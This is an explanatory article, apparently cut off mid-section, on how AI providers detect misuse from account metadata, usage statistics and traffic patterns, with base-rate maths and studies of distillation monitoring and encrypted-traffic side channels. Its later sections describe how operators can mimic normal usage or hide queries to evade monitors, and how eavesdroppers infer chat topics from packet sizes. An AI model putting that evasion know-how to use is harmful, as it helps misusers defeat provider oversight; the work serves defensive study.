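# Detecting AI misuse from metadata and behaviour without reading content

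## What an AI provider can see without reading a prompt

AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid some uses of their models, including fraud, malicious hacking and help with weapons. To find customers who break these rules, they mostly use software to read prompts and responses, and staff sometimes read them too. Each request also leaves a record separate from its text, which includes the account, time, network connection, length and price. Detecting AI misuse from metadata and behaviour means using these records instead of the text. Banks have long used similar records to detect stolen cards without knowing what was bought.

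Detecting misuse without reading content matters most when customers will not let a provider keep their text. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI says its customers handle sensitive material, including financial records, health data and proprietary research. It acknowledges that many of them could not let a provider store this material without breaking security duties or promises to their own clients. A provider that cannot go back to the text has to rely on the rest of the record.

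### One request, from key to response

Most business use of AI models goes through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Before a small firm's tool for summarising customer complaints can send a request, someone at the firm opens an account, gives an email address and a payment card, and creates an API key, a long secret string attached to every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Providers log this administrative activity. OpenAI's *List audit logs* describes timestamped events that include the creation and deletion of keys, invitations to new members and changes to the list of permitted IP addresses.

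The tool then sends its first request, which gives the provider's server an IP address to reply to. That address usually points to a network and a country. The request's headers normally name the client software and its version. They also tend to show whether the request came from a web page, and Anthropic uses this to reject requests sent directly from a browser by customers under one of its privacy arrangements. The server records the time, the key, the model the customer chose and settings such as the maximum length of the answer.

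The model handles text as tokens, each of which may be a whole short word or a piece of a longer one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) estimates that 100 tokens come to about 70 English words, though the ratio varies with the model and the language. Providers charge by the token, so they count the tokens in both the prompt and the response. The server can also log why the model stopped (it had finished, or it hit the length limit) or, if the request failed, the type of error.

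Added up over hours and days, these entries become usage statistics. According to its reference pages, OpenAI's *Usage* interface reports requests, tokens and costs by key, user, project and model, with separate counts for images made, seconds of audio transcribed and web searches run. A sample record in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* covers about six and a half hours of one organisation's activity. It shows 470 requests, 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens, but no text. Each request averaged roughly 300 tokens in and 21 out, or a couple of hundred words in and about fifteen out. A reasonable guess is that a program was sorting or labelling short documents. The numbers would look the same whether those documents were complaints, job applications or stolen emails.

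### Content, metadata and who has access

The terms for this distinction come from work on messaging and social platforms. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, defines metadata as information about a message, file or user, and content as the information in the message or file. For an AI service, content is the prompts and files a user sends to the model and the outputs it returns. Everything in the usage record above is metadata. A pattern in that metadata over time, such as a sudden jump in requests or a change in working hours, is a behavioural signal.

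Pfefferkorn warns that the same data can be content or metadata depending on context. In her example, a picture is content when it appears in the body of a message and metadata when it is the sender's avatar.

She then sorts detection methods by the access they require. A content-dependent method requires the provider to be technically able to access users' content at will, without anyone choosing to share it. A content-oblivious method is one in which the provider cannot, or does not, access content on its own. A user's report of abuse therefore counts as content-oblivious, even though the provider looks at the reported message, because somebody else brought it to the provider's attention.

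User reports are important for messaging services, and Pfefferkorn's respondents rated them the most useful method for most kinds of abuse. They help an AI provider much less. A harassing message has a recipient who may complain, but someone who asks a model for help with a scam is often the only person in the conversation and will not report it. A victim or security researcher can still report the misuse, but usually only after the harm has happened.

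The idea of relying on metadata is older than the commercial market for these models. Solaiman and colleagues discussed "metadata-based prevention" in a report for OpenAI that accompanied the staged release of GPT-2, an early text generator. They suggested that platforms where machine-written spam or propaganda might appear could examine how long a given amount of text took to write, how many accounts shared an IP address and how users were connected. They argued that generators would eventually match human writing so closely that no analysis of the text could tell the two apart, but that the metadata would still be available. Their evidence was fairly thin. They relied on public statements by Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft and on conversations with experts, and gave no measured detection rates. They added in a footnote that they did not consider metadata a panacea.

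The problem is different for an AI provider, which already knows that a machine wrote the output and wants to know what the customer is doing with it. The provider also can't study a network of contacts, one of the platforms' best resources, because an API account has no friends or recipients.

### Four groups of signals

What a provider does have falls into four groups, which differ in how the provider comes by them.

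| Group | Examples | How the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and account | Email address, payment method, country, age of the account, keys created | The customer supplies it, or the account system logs it |
| Usage statistics | Requests per hour, tokens in and out, choice of model, errors, cost | The servers count it for billing and maintenance |
| Links between accounts | A shared card, address range or device; matching hours of activity | The provider compares records across accounts |
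| Derived signals | A classifier's label, a risk score, a count of refusals | Software processes the content and passes on only a result |

A provider can only infer that accounts are linked. Two accounts behind one IP address may belong to one operator or to two students in the same library. A shared payment card is much better evidence of a link than a shared network.

Derived signals cause most of the confusion about what "without reading content" means. OpenAI describes the outputs of its classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible fraud") as metadata derived from customer content. That is fair under Pfefferkorn's definition, since a label is information about a message, but software had to read the message to produce the label. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, even for customers whose prompts it has agreed not to store. A provider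 can therefore hold no prompts and still have a record that an account seems to have asked about explosives. Identity data, usage statistics and account links would exist even if no software had checked the content, so a claim to detect misuse without reading content is much stronger when it rests on those alone.

### Where the border gets blurry

Even exact token counts, which the provider needs for billing, can help narrow down what a text was. If a provider knew that a certain leaked manual ran to exactly 41,387 tokens, an input of that length would suggest that someone had submitted the manual. Hashes, which are short codes computed from data so that identical data always gives the same code, raise a stronger version of this worry. A hash reveals nothing by itself, but anyone who holds a copy of the original can recognise it. In Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a debugging feature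 that briefly keeps hashes and token-count estimates counts as compatible with not storing prompts, but only with qualifications. Pfefferkorn leaves open how to class systems that match uploaded images against hashes of known abuse images. She assumed that her respondents would treat these systems as content scanning, but some brought them up when she asked about metadata.

Tool names are harder to classify as metadata or content. Tools are outside programs that a developer lets a model call, for instance to look up the weather or run a command. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, offers a neutral way to draw the line. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, developers record a tool's name by default, but record its arguments and results only if they opt in, because those may be sensitive. However, developers can name their tools as they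 like, and while a name like "get_weather" reveals little, one like "draft_divorce_petition" can suggest what the user is doing. Anthropic seems to have noticed this problem. Its *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the activity feed that companies can receive about their own staff's use of its Cowork product. In that feed, plugins from outside Anthropic appear under a placeholder name unless the company has chosen to capture tool details.

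Providers also disagree about schemas, the lists of required fields that developers can send to get an answer in a fixed format. OpenAI classes schemas as "system data", alongside account and billing information. Anthropic tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of schemas, including field names and permitted values, because it caches schemas separately and without the protections that prompts receive. Customers write the schemas themselves, and a field for HIV status, for example, reveals a good deal about the task.

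Refusal counts are derived signals. Even if the provider stores only the count, each refusal is an output that the model produces by processing a prompt. Three hundred refusals in a day would justify reviewing an account, but the count alone could not distinguish an attacker from a laboratory that tests safeguards.

The distinction is still useful. Signals can be compared by what had to process the text to produce them, and by how much of the text someone could infer from them. Payment card details don't depend on processing the text and reveal little about it. A classifier has to process the text to produce its label, and a descriptive tool name can reveal a lot about what the text says.

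### Three promises that are easy to confuse

An AI provider may promise that its staff do not read content, that it does not keep content, or that it cannot read content. Customers and commentators often treat these different promises as the same.

A provider's commitment not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request is usually called zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI and Anthropic both offer it to approved business customers, with exceptions. OpenAI still retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. The original form of ZDR also does not cover every model. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises otherwise or the customer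 joins a newer scheme in which the customer controls the stored data.

Under ZDR, OpenAI still runs automated safety checks on the text of each interaction as the request passes through, then discards the text. In Pfefferkorn's terms, these checks are content-dependent, even though OpenAI holds the text only briefly.

A provider can also keep all content but promise that staff will not read it. Under one such arrangement, OpenAI keeps customers' text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and bars human review unless the law requires it. A promise may also cover only some of the data a provider stores. OpenAI's "Modified Abuse Monitoring" excludes customer content from the logs it keeps for catching misuse, but product features that save conversations still save them.

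The strongest privacy promise is that the provider cannot read content, but an ordinary AI service cannot fully make it. An encrypted messaging app can carry text that only the recipient can open. With an AI service, the recipient is the provider's own computer, where the model must process the text to answer. The provider can still encrypt the stored copy afterwards with keys that only the customer holds.

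A provider's promises about customer content have little effect on detection from metadata. Account details, token counts and billing records fall outside the definition of customer content, so the provider can keep collecting them.

### When the pattern is the offence

How much a provider can detect without reading prompts depends on the kind of misuse. In some kinds, the pattern of activity is itself the violation. Someone who uses a stolen API key breaks the rules whatever they ask, and the signs are requests from a new network, at new hours, and perhaps a sudden switch to the most expensive model. Registering fake accounts in bulk is also a violation regardless of what the prompts contain. So is unauthorised resale through a relay, a reseller that passes many customers' requests through accounts it controls. A distillation campaign, which queries a model in bulk, against its terms, to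 train another model on the outputs, needs a large volume of requests almost by definition. The provider could in principle establish any of these violations without reading a prompt, but it would need more evidence than an unusual pattern, because legitimate customers also open many accounts and run very large automated jobs.

OpenAI argues that harmful intent may become clear only when someone views many interactions together, as when people repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or coordinate across accounts. A provider can detect the repetition and coordination from metadata, but not the intent behind them.

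In some cases, a harmful request differs from a harmless one only in its subject matter. A question about how to make a nerve agent and one about how to make sourdough could both be forty tokens long and sent once, on a weekday afternoon, from a five-year-old account with a valid card.

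## The statistical limits of detection without content

Almost all of a provider's customers are doing nothing wrong. Even when metadata separates misuse from ordinary use fairly well, a small error rate across so many honest accounts can produce far more false flags than there are offenders.

### Why a good detector can be wrong 99% of the time

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them are misusing its model. The base rate, or share of accounts misusing the model, is then 0.01%. A detector that works on metadata flags 90% of the misusing accounts (its recall) and 1% of the legitimate ones (its false-positive rate). Most people would call that a good detector.

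Suppose a detector screens one million accounts, 100 of which are involved in misuse. It flags 90 of those 100, along with 1% of the 999,900 legitimate accounts, or 9,999. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are involved in misuse, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer who checked the flagged accounts in random order would check about 112, on average, for each case of misuse found.

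Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of all accounts that are both misusing and flagged is b × r, and the share that are both legitimate and flagged is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When misuse is this rare, f matters much more than r. Perfect recall would lift precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate does far more, as the same example shows at a constant recall of 90%:

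| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

To be right half the time, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 11,000.

The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to software that watches for intruders. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines produce a million log entries a day, about 20 of them traces of an intrusion. If a detector caught every trace and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 of the other entries, about 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms was the limiting factor, and found that several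 detectors with published results had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) said the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a "low" false-alarm rate. The answer depends on the base rate. In the table, a false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves eleven wrong flags for each right one. If 1% of accounts were misusing the model, even the original detector's flags would be right nearly half the time. A provider therefore gains a lot by running a detector on a group where it already expects misuse, such as accounts that share a payment card with a banned one.

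A false-positive rate also needs a unit of time. A detector that wrongly flags a random 0.1% of honest accounts each day will have flagged about 31% of them at least once by the end of a year. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same unusual customers, so fewer people would be flagged, but those few would be flagged often.

### The ceiling on any detector

Better engineering can improve a detector only up to a limit set by the data. Recall minus the false-positive rate cannot exceed the total variation distance between the metadata of misuse and the metadata of legitimate use. This distance is the largest difference, across all sets of patterns a detector could flag, between the share of misusing accounts that show a pattern in the set and the share of legitimate accounts that do. It is 0 when the two groups show the same patterns at the same rates and 1 when they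 have no pattern in common.

Suppose a provider sorts accounts into four patterns according to a week of activity:

| Pattern | Legitimate accounts | Misusing accounts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few requests, office hours | 60% | 30% | −30 |
| Few requests, all hours | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Many requests, office hours | 15% | 20% | +5 |
| Many requests, all hours | 5% | 30% | +25 |

The positive differences add up to 30 points, so the distance is 0.30. This is the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate that any rule based on these four categories can achieve. A detector achieves it by flagging both high-volume patterns, which gives a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 20%.

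The bound follows almost directly from the definition, since a detector is just a choice of which patterns to flag. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software meant to detect machine-written essays. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) states it for any monitor that sees only selected variables from a longer record, as a provider with only metadata does. The best possible test reaches the bound. According to *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), its rates of missed cases and false flags add up to exactly 1 minus the distance. But building that test requires knowing what both groups look like, and a provider knows misuse mainly from the cases it has already caught.

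Access to the text can improve the best achievable detection performance but cannot reduce it, because a detector with the text can still use only metadata and behaviour.

The ceiling limits the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, which is different from precision. In the four-pattern table, the most suspicious pattern is six times as common among misusing accounts. Flagging it alone in the million-account example would produce 30 true flags and 49,995 false ones, a precision of 0.06%. A pattern shown by 2% of misusing accounts and no honest ones would give perfect precision even if the total distance were only 0.02, but it would miss 98 of the 100 offenders. A small distance rules out catching most misuse with few false flags. A recall of 90% at the 0.009% false-positive rate needs a distance of at least 0.8999, so the two groups would have to be almost completely separate.

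### Testers and attackers

Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into the companies' own systems. Testers and attackers may use the same software on the same model, in long bursts that run through the night. If their metadata is identical, every detector that relies on it flags testers at the same rate as attackers.

Detection is almost as hard when an honest subgroup closely resembles attackers without matching them exactly. Garland shows that the false-positive rate within any subgroup is at least the recall minus the distance between that subgroup and the detector's target. If testers are at a distance of 0.05 from attackers, a detector that catches 80% of attackers must flag at least 75% of testers. If the million accounts include 1,000 testers and 100 attackers, it wrongly flags at least 750 testers while catching 80 attackers. Its precision is then below 10% even if it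 flags no other honest customer. Those 750 errors add only 0.075 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, so a provider that looked only at the overall rate could miss that it was flagging most of the testers.

A security tester differs from an attacker in having permission, which is usually in a contract that the provider has never seen. Reading prompts may not distinguish them either, since a tester's requests can look much like an attacker's. One person can also be both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder who claimed to have collected legitimate bug-bounty payments, the rewards companies offer for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the intruder had broken into and extorted.

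Groups of accounts raise the same difficulty. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers an honest group that sometimes behaves exactly like a distillation campaign. Any rule that flags the campaign also flags this group. If such a group appears in one week out of ten, a monitor allowed false alarms in at most 1% of weeks can therefore catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. Khilar's own monitor had the same problem even though it read the queries. When honest groups ran a standard maths test through 3 or 10 accounts, it raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

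### How evidence adds up

A single request is rarely strong evidence of misuse, but many weak signs together can be. A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it occurs with misuse than with legitimate use. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of misuse by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the sign. The detector in the worked example has a ratio of 90% to 1%, or 90. Before a flag, the odds that an account is misusing the model are 1 to 9,999. Afterwards they are 90 to 9,999, which corresponds to the 0.9% precision in that example. A second, independent flag of the same strength would raise the probability to 45%, and a third to about 99%.

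Much weaker signs also work if there are enough of them. Suppose 60% of an attacker's requests arrive at night, against 50% of everyone else's. A night request then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and a daytime request 0.8. Khilar cites a classic result by the statistician Wald on tests that continue until the evidence is strong enough. The best such test needs about ln(1/α)/D observations on average, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm and D is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when misuse is under way. In this example D is about 0.020, so reaching a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 takes roughly 460 requests. If the attacker's night share were 55%, it would take about 1,840. Halving the difference quadruples the number of requests needed, which is consistent with a result Garland reports that the number of samples needed grows as one over the square of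 the distance.

There is also a minimum number of requests needed to reach a given total distance. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) notes that, for independent observations, the total distance is at most the sum of the individual distances. Each request in the night example contributes 0.10, so a total of 0.90 requires at least nine requests. If each request contributes nothing, the total is zero however many requests there are.

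All of this assumes that the observations are independent, and often they aren't. A nurse who works nights and sends every request after dark would exceed a combined ratio of 10,000 at the 51st request. The provider would have counted one fact, that this customer is awake at night, 51 times. A sound calculation would treat the customer's schedule as a single piece of evidence, perhaps with a ratio of two or three.

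Treating related observations as independent can also make a detector look safer than it is. Khilar's query monitor raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, which would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.3% if the windows were independent. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share its holidays, deadlines and news. Counting weeks instead, Khilar could say only that the rate was below about 12%. Traffic also changes over time. Khilar set thresholds once, on early weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of later ones, but they gave false alarms in 12%.

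Account linking lets a provider pool evidence. Forty-six accounts that send ten requests each have too little history to judge separately, but together they supply the 460 requests in the night example. In Khilar's study, monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially no distributed campaigns, while one that looked for groups caught the campaigns built from public datasets in 86–100% of weeks. Khilar's monitors read the queries, but the benefit of pooling doesn't depend on that.

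Detecting misuse across linked accounts depends on correct links. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false links. Correct links can also mislead, because honest companies sometimes run one job through several accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the start and finish times of requests to find accounts that run on the same machinery, and a legitimate company that shared its work across ten keys looked exactly like a campaign. The base rate therefore matters for groups as well as for single accounts. If honest groups and campaigns trigger alarms equally often, half the alarms are right when there are as many honest groups as campaigns, 9% when there are ten honest groups for each campaign, and 1% when there are a hundred.

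Nobody seems to know the real ratio. Khilar searched three hours of traffic from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models, and found one group of accounts in each hour that appeared to take turns under a shared program. Two of the three groups were found only in a second search. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Khilar could not tell whether the groups were legitimate.

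### Making misuse expensive

A provider can make some misuse harder without identifying who is responsible. If it limits each account to T requests a day, an operator who wants to send N requests a day needs at least N/T accounts. Sending a million requests a day takes at least 100 accounts under a limit of 10,000, and at least 10,000 accounts under a limit of 100. T can be a published quota or the daily volume above which the provider reviews an account, since an operator who wants to avoid review has to stay below that volume too.

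The operator has to replace the accounts that the provider bans. If an account costs c dollars to set up, lasts L days and is limited to T requests a day, the operator pays c/(T × L) dollars in account costs for each request, so lower limits and quicker bans reinforce each other. With $5 accounts, a limit of 100 requests a day and a life of ten days, that is half a cent per request. If the provider bans accounts after one day, the cost rises to five cents, or $50,000 a day for an operator who wants a million requests a day.

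Some operators will pay for a great many accounts. The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) ran over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 670 per account. But raising costs can still shrink an operation, even if every operator stays anonymous. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) measures progress by how much data distillers collect, and reports early evidence of a 90 to 99 percent fall. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on that announcement, mentions two measures that raise operators' costs: tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract the model's reasoning, and charges for requests that the safeguards block. Those defences also use classifiers that read content, so the fall does not show what limits and metadata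 could do alone.

The argument is weak when N is small. Someone with one question about a nerve agent needs only one account, and any limit that honest customers can work under will let that question through. The provider can add at most the price of an account to that person's costs. A romance scammer who sends 400 messages a day is an intermediate case. Under a limit of 100 messages a day per account, the scammer needs four accounts, which is little more than a nuisance.

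Low limits also restrict large honest customers, so the provider has to make exceptions for them. Attackers then have more reason to steal or imitate accounts with exceptions.

Operators can try to imitate normal use by reducing the distance, D, between their metadata and everyone else's. Partial imitation delays detection: by Wald's formula, halving D doubles the time the provider must watch. Exact imitation defeats every test on the same data, but ordinary use is slow and modest in volume, so copying it at scale tends to reduce output. Khilar simulated this for timing data, against real background traffic from Chutes. When quotas were tight and the operator could run few requests at once, the best way to escape every detector kept 55–61% of normal throughput. When quotas were loose, the operator could escape with almost no loss of throughput. An operator who copied the pauses of real light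 users kept only 11–15%.

Khilar's query study found a similar limit on how much an operator can hide. The number of extra requests that can escape notice grows only with the square root of the total, so four times the traffic hides twice as many. In Khilar's data, about 1.5% of ordinary queries were in the area that interested the attacker. An operator sending about 19,700 queries over twelve weeks could hide about 51 queries in that area, beyond the roughly 290 that ordinary traffic of that volume would contain. This assumes that the monitor knows which accounts to watch; an operator it has not located can hide more. The calculation concerns the topics of queries, but the same relation applies to the hour of a request or any other recorded feature.

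### A cheap screen, then a closer look

A provider can also accept that most flags from metadata will be wrong and use them only to choose which accounts to review more closely. In the worked example, the metadata screen passes 10,089 accounts to this second review. Suppose the second review also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on those accounts.

| Stage | Misusing accounts left | Legitimate accounts left | Precision |
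|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the metadata screen | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After closer review | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Adding the second stage raises precision fiftyfold, and the provider looks closely at only about 1% of its accounts. However, the two stages together catch 81 of the 100 offenders, while the screen alone catches 90. The second stage misses nine offenders that the screen flagged, and it cannot recover the ten that the screen missed.

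The calculation works only if the second stage has new information. The 9,999 honest accounts reach it because their metadata resembles misuse. A reviewer who looked at the same records might wrongly confirm half of these accounts, and precision would then be 1.6%. New information could be the text itself, proof of identity, a penetration tester's contract or the customer's reply to an email. Under zero data retention the earlier text no longer exists, so the provider has to ask the customer or examine later requests as they pass through.

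Sources on intrusion detection disagree about how many false alarms the second stage should have to handle. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) covers intruders who attack a computer using its own legitimate tools. Its detector produced far more false positives than expected, but the paper recommends accepting them and having analysts sort through them, because stricter settings might miss real attacks. Axelsson was more pessimistic about analysts, and judged from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants that most people would have lost faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. In the worked example, more than 99% of the screen's flags are false. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 42 working weeks to review them all and would find a real case every two or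 three days.

Axelsson's worry seems the stronger one if people do all of the second stage, but weaker if software does most of it. A provider can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting suits weak signs that recur, such as use at odd hours or steady high volume, but is a poor choice when a single request could do serious harm.

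The stages can also run in the opposite order. Khilar's timing study starts with a few accounts flagged by a precise alarm, then uses timing to rank all the others by how well they fit the same operation. The alarm has already dealt with the low base rate, so the ranking only has to find accounts related to a known case. In one test, a fifth of a simulated campaign's accounts were known and the campaign sent requests to its accounts at random. Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign contained, and 72% of them belonged to it. The figure fell to 29% for a campaign that sent each request to whichever account was least busy. It was 100% for the legitimate company, so an investigator who started from a mistaken alarm would be led to the rest of an innocent customer's accounts. Khilar recommends using timing for triage and for tracing related accounts, behind a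 content alarm or human review, and advises against automatic enforcement.

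## Experiments on what traffic metadata reveals about AI use

How well any detector can perform depends on how much misuse and ordinary use differ in the metadata, and this has to be measured. The best controlled measurements come from research on a related problem, in which an eavesdropper watches the encrypted traffic between a user and an AI service and tries to guess what they are discussing. The eavesdropper cannot read the text, so these experiments measure how much the size and timing of the traffic reveal on their own.

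### Why encrypted streaming leaks information

AI services normally encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), as most websites do. TLS hides the words of a message but not its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) report in *Whisper Leak* that, with modern ciphers, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant.

Chatbots leak more information when they stream their answers, because the length of a complete answer would reveal fairly little. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. If each token travels in its own message and encryption adds 100 bytes to each message, then messages of 103, 101, 106 and 111 bytes carry tokens of 3, 1, 6 and 11 characters. Those lengths fit an answer that begins "Yes, money laundering" (counting the spaces). They also fit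 many other answers, but fewer remain possible as the sequence grows. The time between messages reveals some information too, because common speed-up techniques let a model produce predictable text faster.

In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used this leak to reconstruct plausible sentences from token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested only whether an eavesdropper could tell that a conversation was about one chosen topic.

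### One question, 28 models

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their topic. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions, sampled from the website Quora, once each. They inserted random extra spaces into the questions so that a provider could not answer from a stored copy, and recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted piece of the replies.

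For each model, they then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest. One used decision trees (LightGBM), one was a recurrent neural network (an LSTM), and one adapted BERT, an older language model, to read sizes and gaps as if they were words. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training for testing.

They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A classifier gives every conversation a score, and its user picks a threshold above which to flag conversations. Lowering the threshold catches more of the target conversations, which raises recall, but usually adds false flags, which lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is 100% if every target conversation scores higher than every other conversation. Random scores give an area about equal to the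 share of targets in the test data, so the same classifier gets a lower AUPRC where targets are rarer.

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%. Their results table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%, but the discrepancy makes little practical difference. The attack scored lower on Google's Gemini models, at 82–84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71–78%. Random scoring would have reached nearly 50%, because almost half of the test data seem to have been money-laundering questions.

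Message sizes mattered much more than timing for the most exposed models. On Mistral Large, the LSTM reached 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone. This may explain why the two Gemini 1.5 Flash models were harder to read, since they sent about 55 tokens in each message, which hid the length of each token. Grouping tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon's Nova Pro sent roughly one token at a time and was still among the hardest models to read.

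### Does 100% precision survive at 10,000 to 1?

A real eavesdropper would face a far lower base rate, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching 5–20% of the target conversations. For eight of those models, projected precision stayed at 100% even at 50% recall. If correct, these projections would be an exception to the base-rate problem.

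The projection applies the test's false-positive rate to the larger crowd. If a classifier made no false flags in the test, its projected precision is 100% however rare the target is. But the test is finite, so the true false-positive rate may still be above zero.

According to the rule of three, an event that has not happened in n independent trials could still have a probability as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because an event with probability p fails to happen n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

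The paper does not state how many unrelated questions were in the test sets, but the number was probably about 2,343, a fifth of 11,716. Four models drop from 100% precision at 20% recall to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false flag among 2,343 unrelated questions would produce that drop, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) is 10.5%. The table shows the lowest precision compatible with no false flags, both for 2,343 unrelated questions and for the most generous assumption, that the test used all 11,716.

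| Unrelated questions, none flagged | Upper limit on false-positive rate | False flags per 10,000 | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,716 | 0.026% | 2.6 | 2% | 7% | 16% |
| 2,343 | 0.128% | 12.8 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 4% |

So even with a perfect test result, the true precision could be a few per cent or close to 100%, and the experiment was too small to show which. To show that at least half the flags would be right at 20% recall, the researchers would have needed about 150,000 unrelated questions with no false flags. They repeated the experiment with five random splits, but this doesn't help much because each split draws on the same questions.

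The researchers urge a conservative reading of the projections. Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) also warns that the volume and diversity of the data limit the projections, but it still describes the attack as a practical threat.

The choice of unrelated questions probably inflates the result as well. A random sample from Quora contains few questions like "Is tax evasion illegal?", whose answers would have a similar shape to the target answers. A classifier could do well by recognising a short legal answer that begins with "yes", and would then also flag many people with ordinary legal questions, such as law students. None of the 100 target questions is misuse, since someone who asks whether money laundering is a crime is at least as likely to be a bank employee in compliance training as a launderer.

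### Agents leave longer trails

An agent is a program that lets a model plan a task and use tools such as web search. Its traffic has more structure than a chat's. When an agent makes an image, for instance, the traffic consists of some text, a wait, and then a large burst of data.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built a system called AgentPrint to exploit this. They cut each recording into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each slice, and trained a neural network on these counts. It was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of activity was taking place, and 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 agents the user was talking to. The F1-score for the second task, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.866. When the traffic could also come from agents outside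 the training set, the median F1-score across the 50 agents stayed above 0.80.

These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers wrote prompts to make each agent use its main function, because agents often answer casual questions with ordinary text, and their traffic then looks much alike. For example, an email-writing agent asked about a headache would leave little trace of being an email agent.

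In the second half of the study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a person's mix of agents reveals their occupation. They grouped 923 occupations into 12 categories, simulated users in each, and had the system predict the three most likely categories for each user. The correct category was among the three 73.9% of the time for occupations with high exposure to AI, and 58.9% of the time across all 923. Random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time if the categories were equally common. Using the reported preferences of 49 real people, accuracy was 69.1%, with a margin of error of about 13 points because the sample was small. Accuracy rose with the number of agents observed per user.

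The second result is probably more relevant to misuse detection. A provider that runs the agents already knows which one a customer is using, so it doesn't need to identify the agent from packets. It could still use a customer's history of tool use to make guesses about the person, but some of those guesses would be wrong, and the method would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong.

### What happens when conditions change

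A classifier that works in one set-up may fail in another, and a provider's customers constantly change their prompts, settings and software. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly than earlier work in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 openly available models, giving 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of shared task, from bargaining to fixing software. They report 2,838 of these team runs in the abstract, but 3,970 with usable recordings in the body of the paper.

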